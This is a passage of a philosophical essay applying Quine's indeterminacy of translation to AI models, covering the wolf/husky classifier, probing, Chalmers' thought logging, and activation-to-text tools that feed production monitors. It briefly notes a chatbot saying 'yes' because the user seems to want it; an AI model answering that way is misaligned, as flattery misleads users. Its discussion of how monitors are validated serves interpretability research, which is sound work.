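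George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds a deeper reason. For Quine, "Smith's word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" means only that a successful translation pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit". If an equally successful translation pairs it with "cabbage", and adjusts everything else to fit, there is no further question about what Smith really refers to. Fatherhood is a natural relation that holds whether or not anyone knows about it, and a DNA test can reveal it. On this view, reference is not such a relation, so no scan could reveal what Smith refers to.

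This explains why Quine was so confident, but George adds that Quine assumed this view of reference more than he defended it. Someone who thinks reference is a real relation between speakers and things can reject the assumption, and then a scan might be informative.

George sees a different problem in the evidence itself. Quine's linguist records which sentences a speaker assents to, and Quine insisted that this evidence be public. If assent is a mental act of agreement, it isn't public. Quine once suggested identifying assent with muscle activity, but George objects that nobody can see the muscle fibres outside an operating room.

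Chatbots have a version of this problem. A chatbot may print "yes" because the answer is correct, because the user seems to want that answer, or because it is playing a character. Its output alone may not show which. Internal evidence could therefore help even a follower of Quine, who has to know which answers count as assent before starting to translate.

### Knowing what one means

John Searle objected that Quine had left out the speaker's own point of view. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, he describes Quine's starting point as a pattern of stimuli and a pattern of learned responses, with no thoughts or inner meanings to connect them. Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* quotes Searle's main complaint that, if Quine were right, there would not be "any difference for me between meaning rabbit or rabbit stage". Searle thought we know from our own case that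 there is a difference, so a theory that denies it must be wrong. Simon Blackburn similarly wrote that an outsider might find his words indeterminate, but that he knew what he meant when he said that rabbits are good to eat.

Hossein Khani replies that Quine could not simply give up behaviourism about language, because it followed from his physicalism. If so, Quine could accept Searle's objection only by giving up physicalism too, but that doesn't show that Searle is mistaken.

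George's account suggests another reply. Quine agreed that in his own language "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and he considered this trivial. Every English speaker accepts the sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits", even one whose words a foreigner could translate as being about rabbit parts, so certainty about the sentence is no evidence against that translation. Searle would answer that he knows more than the sentence, because he can tell the thought of a rabbit from the thought of a rabbit stage. The remaining question is whether introspection reveals thoughts with definite objects or only more sentences that someone could reinterpret.

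A chatbot will also answer that by "rabbit" it means rabbits and not rabbit stages. But it was trained on text by people, who say the same thing, so we should expect this answer whether or not the chatbot has anything like the knowledge Searle claimed for himself. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether it does. Even if Searle was right that people have evidence about their own meanings that outsiders lack, no one can use his argument to show that a model's words mean something, though they still might.

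If Chomsky was right, the question of whether a model's word refers to rabbits or rabbit stages has an answer, and the model's internal states are further data about it. On Quine's view, even reading all of those states would not settle the question. Kirk objects that Quine can reach this result only by deciding in advance that such data don't count.

### The wolf in the snow

One much-discussed failure of a machine looks like a case of "gavagai". In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues described an image classifier that had to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and the classifier learned to call a picture "wolf" if it contained snow. (The researchers had chosen the photographs deliberately, to see whether people would notice the fault.)

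*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* compares this classifier with Quine's linguist and describes it as facing the inscrutability of reference. The comparison fits the training photographs, because they don't settle whether the label goes with the animal or the snow, but it stops fitting once someone takes another photograph.

| Photograph | Answer if "wolf" goes with wolves | Answer if "wolf" goes with snow |
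|---|---|---|
| wolf on snow | wolf | wolf |
| husky on grass | husky | husky |
| wolf on grass | wolf | husky |
| husky on snow | husky | wolf |

The first two rows are like the training set, and both interpretations fit them. One picture of a wolf on grass is enough to tell the interpretations apart. This is ordinary underdetermination, like the linguist's early doubt about whether "gavagai" meant "white". But no photograph of a rabbit could distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part".

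Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, lets researchers estimate how much each part of an existing photograph contributed to the classifier's answer. It hides different parts of the image and records how the answer changes. If hiding the snow changes the answer from "wolf" to "husky" and hiding the animal does not, the classifier is relying on the snow.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* argues that the hope of fully explaining neural networks is undoubtedly in vain. This is plausible, because an explanation short enough to be useful has to leave something out, just as a map does. But the paper also argues that it makes no sense to ask why a particular neuron gives a particular result. The snow example counts against this more sweeping claim, because people asked why the classifier gave its answer and found a reason that was correct and useful.

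### Shared concepts

*Concept Alignment* also uses the wolf example but draws a more hopeful lesson. It takes Quine's argument to show that fluent English is not enough to establish mutual understanding, and proposes judging understanding by shared conceptual structure instead of performance in language. It therefore calls for research comparing how people and machines represent the world.

In one of its examples, an adult pours the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. A young child who has watched the pouring will still believe that the tall glass has more juice. The child and the adult both use the word "more", but the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume, so they might disagree about how to share the juice fairly.

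This is a good reason to care about concepts, but the child and the adult say different things about the glasses, while nothing anyone says shows whether they mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. The gavagai argument is therefore a poor guide to the failures that *Concept Alignment* is meant to prevent, which include a self-driving car that did not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

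Researchers can compare two systems' concepts by measuring whether both treat the same things as similar. *Concept Alignment* concedes that a match would not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. A proxy function would also preserve any such match, so shared structure alone cannot determine what words refer to. The proposal's stated goal is communication that works just as it does between people, so performance is again the standard of success.

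The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick gives internal evidence a more modest role. In *Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models* (2023), she argues that whether a model is a plausible account of human language depends on the representations and procedures behind its behaviour, which researchers have to discover by experiment. She thinks it is too early to conclude that models lack symbols or grounding. On her view, thought experiments such as the octopus can't show what training has produced inside a model.

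### Same answers, different insides

Some differences that don't show in behaviour are easy to see by looking inside a system. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, stores a table of past observations. The other, EQUATION, computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

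Someone who thinks understanding means performing well will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks it depends on what is inside the program will prefer EQUATION, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. But even if the two programs gave identical answers to every test question, anyone who read their code could tell them apart.

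The code cannot show that EQUATION is about falling objects, because every step inside the program also fits a calculation of kinetic energy. The kinetic energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a body of 9.8 kilograms, that is 0.5 × 9.8 × v², the same calculation as for the distance fallen. If the input is 2, the program prints 19.6, which could be the distance in metres that an object falls in 2 seconds or the energy in joules of a 9.8-kilogram body moving at 2 metres per second.

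In this case we can tell what the program is about by looking outside it. If it gets its input from a stopwatch and its programmers tested it by dropping stones, it is about falling. Chen and colleagues therefore allow an account of understanding to include a requirement about a system's history. A language model's internal numbers likewise need some connection to rabbits before anyone can say they represent rabbits.

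### Recording a model's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to identify a model's beliefs and goals as well as its concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he challenges them to build a "thought logging" system that records all of a model's relevant beliefs, desires and similar states over time. Such a log might include, for example, the model's belief that the user is in Paris and its goal of booking a train.

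Chalmers examines several existing methods, including probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect information in a model's activations, the numbers that its units compute while it runs. A probe might reliably detect when a model is processing something about rabbits without showing whether the model believes that a rabbit is present, doubts it, or has the goal of finding one. To tell these apart, researchers also have to know how the model uses the internal state that the probe detects. Chalmers therefore also considers philosophical theories of what gives an internal state its content.

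In *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* (1974), Darmstadter argued against Quine by treating each belief as a set of brain states. Suppose that two people accept the same sentence but are in different brain states, which lead them to act differently. People often predict what others will do by imagining what they would do if they accepted the same sentences, so these two would keep making mistakes about each other. Darmstadter thought that the need to predict one another would gradually reduce such differences between speakers, although he admitted that his arguments were far too weak to establish this.

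His test is useful for machines. A chatbot might agree that a guest with a peanut allergy must not eat peanuts, and then plan a dinner with satay sauce, which contains them. Anyone who relied on its agreement would predict the wrong menu, which is a reason to doubt that "allergy" plays its usual role in the chatbot. But the test can't distinguish between Quine's rival translations of "gavagai", because someone who wants to stroke a rabbit and someone who wants to stroke an undetached rabbit part will reach for the same animal.

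### Two explanations of one unit

Researchers with full access to a network can still find more than one explanation of it. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are each either true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could fit the same network.

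A hypothetical unit with two inputs shows how one mechanism can have two interpretations. The unit outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If 1 stands for "true" | If 0 stands for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
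| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |

In the third column, the output is true only if both inputs are true, so the unit computes "and". In the last column, the output is true if at least one input is true, so it computes "or". Further measurements of the unit cannot support one column over the other, because both are consistent with every number in the first two. Changing an input by hand would not help either.

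This may be harmless. Suppose each input is 1 when a certain door is open and 0 when it is closed. One engineer describes an output of 1 as "both doors are open", and another an output of 0 as "at least one door is closed". Both are right, and neither has missed a fact about the doors. Davidson thought rival assignments of reference were like this.

Other cases are more like the wolf and the snow. If two parts of a network can each produce the right answer, there is still a fact about which one the network relies on when both are present. Researchers can investigate this by disabling each in turn, or both. Finding more than one explanation therefore doesn't by itself support Quine. Researchers first have to check whether the explanations differ about anything an experiment could change.

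Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations need to be unique, since it may be enough that they let people predict and control a network. That seems a reasonable standard for an engineer, but it doesn't answer Quine's question, because he never denied that rival translations could all be useful.

### Translating activations into English

Some recent tools describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base monitors that it runs in production on such tools, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

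A tool of this kind is much like Quine's translator, except that it translates activations instead of foreign sentences. Its output must be tested separately, because fluent English is not evidence of accuracy. Suppose a user asks for help with fractions and the tool outputs, "The model thinks the user is a child." The tool may have found this belief in the activations. But if it can recover the user's question, it may have guessed from the question that the user is a child, as any reader would.

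Researchers could check this by giving the model a fact that no one could guess, such as a random number, and seeing whether the tool reports it. They could also compare the tool with a program that sees only the user's request. Finally, they could alter the activations that supposedly represent "child" and see whether the model starts to explain fractions as it would to an adult. If the tool passed all these tests, researchers would have some reason to trust its reports about what information the model has and how the model uses it.

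But a second tool could write "undetached rabbit part" wherever the first writes "rabbit", adjust its other words as Quine's translator does, and pass the same tests. We would also have to understand the first tool's report, which we would do by taking its word "rabbit" to mean what ours does.

Internal evidence does bear on one version of the rabbit-part hypothesis. On the adjusted translation, a speaker who counts gavagais counts two parts as one whenever they belong to the same animal. If a model counted the rabbits in a picture this way, we might find separate states for the ears, feet and tails, followed by a step that groups them by animal. If we instead found a single state for each animal and no grouping step, the model would not be counting this way. Researchers can check whether a model contains the extra step, whereas Gareth Evans could say only that whole rabbits give a simpler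 account of the speaker's words.

Quine's translator could accept this result and still hold that each state stands for the parts of one animal. The disagreement would then be about whether a state that responds to a whole animal must refer to the whole animal, not about how the model works. The same disagreement would arise over a state in a person's brain, if anyone could read it as easily.
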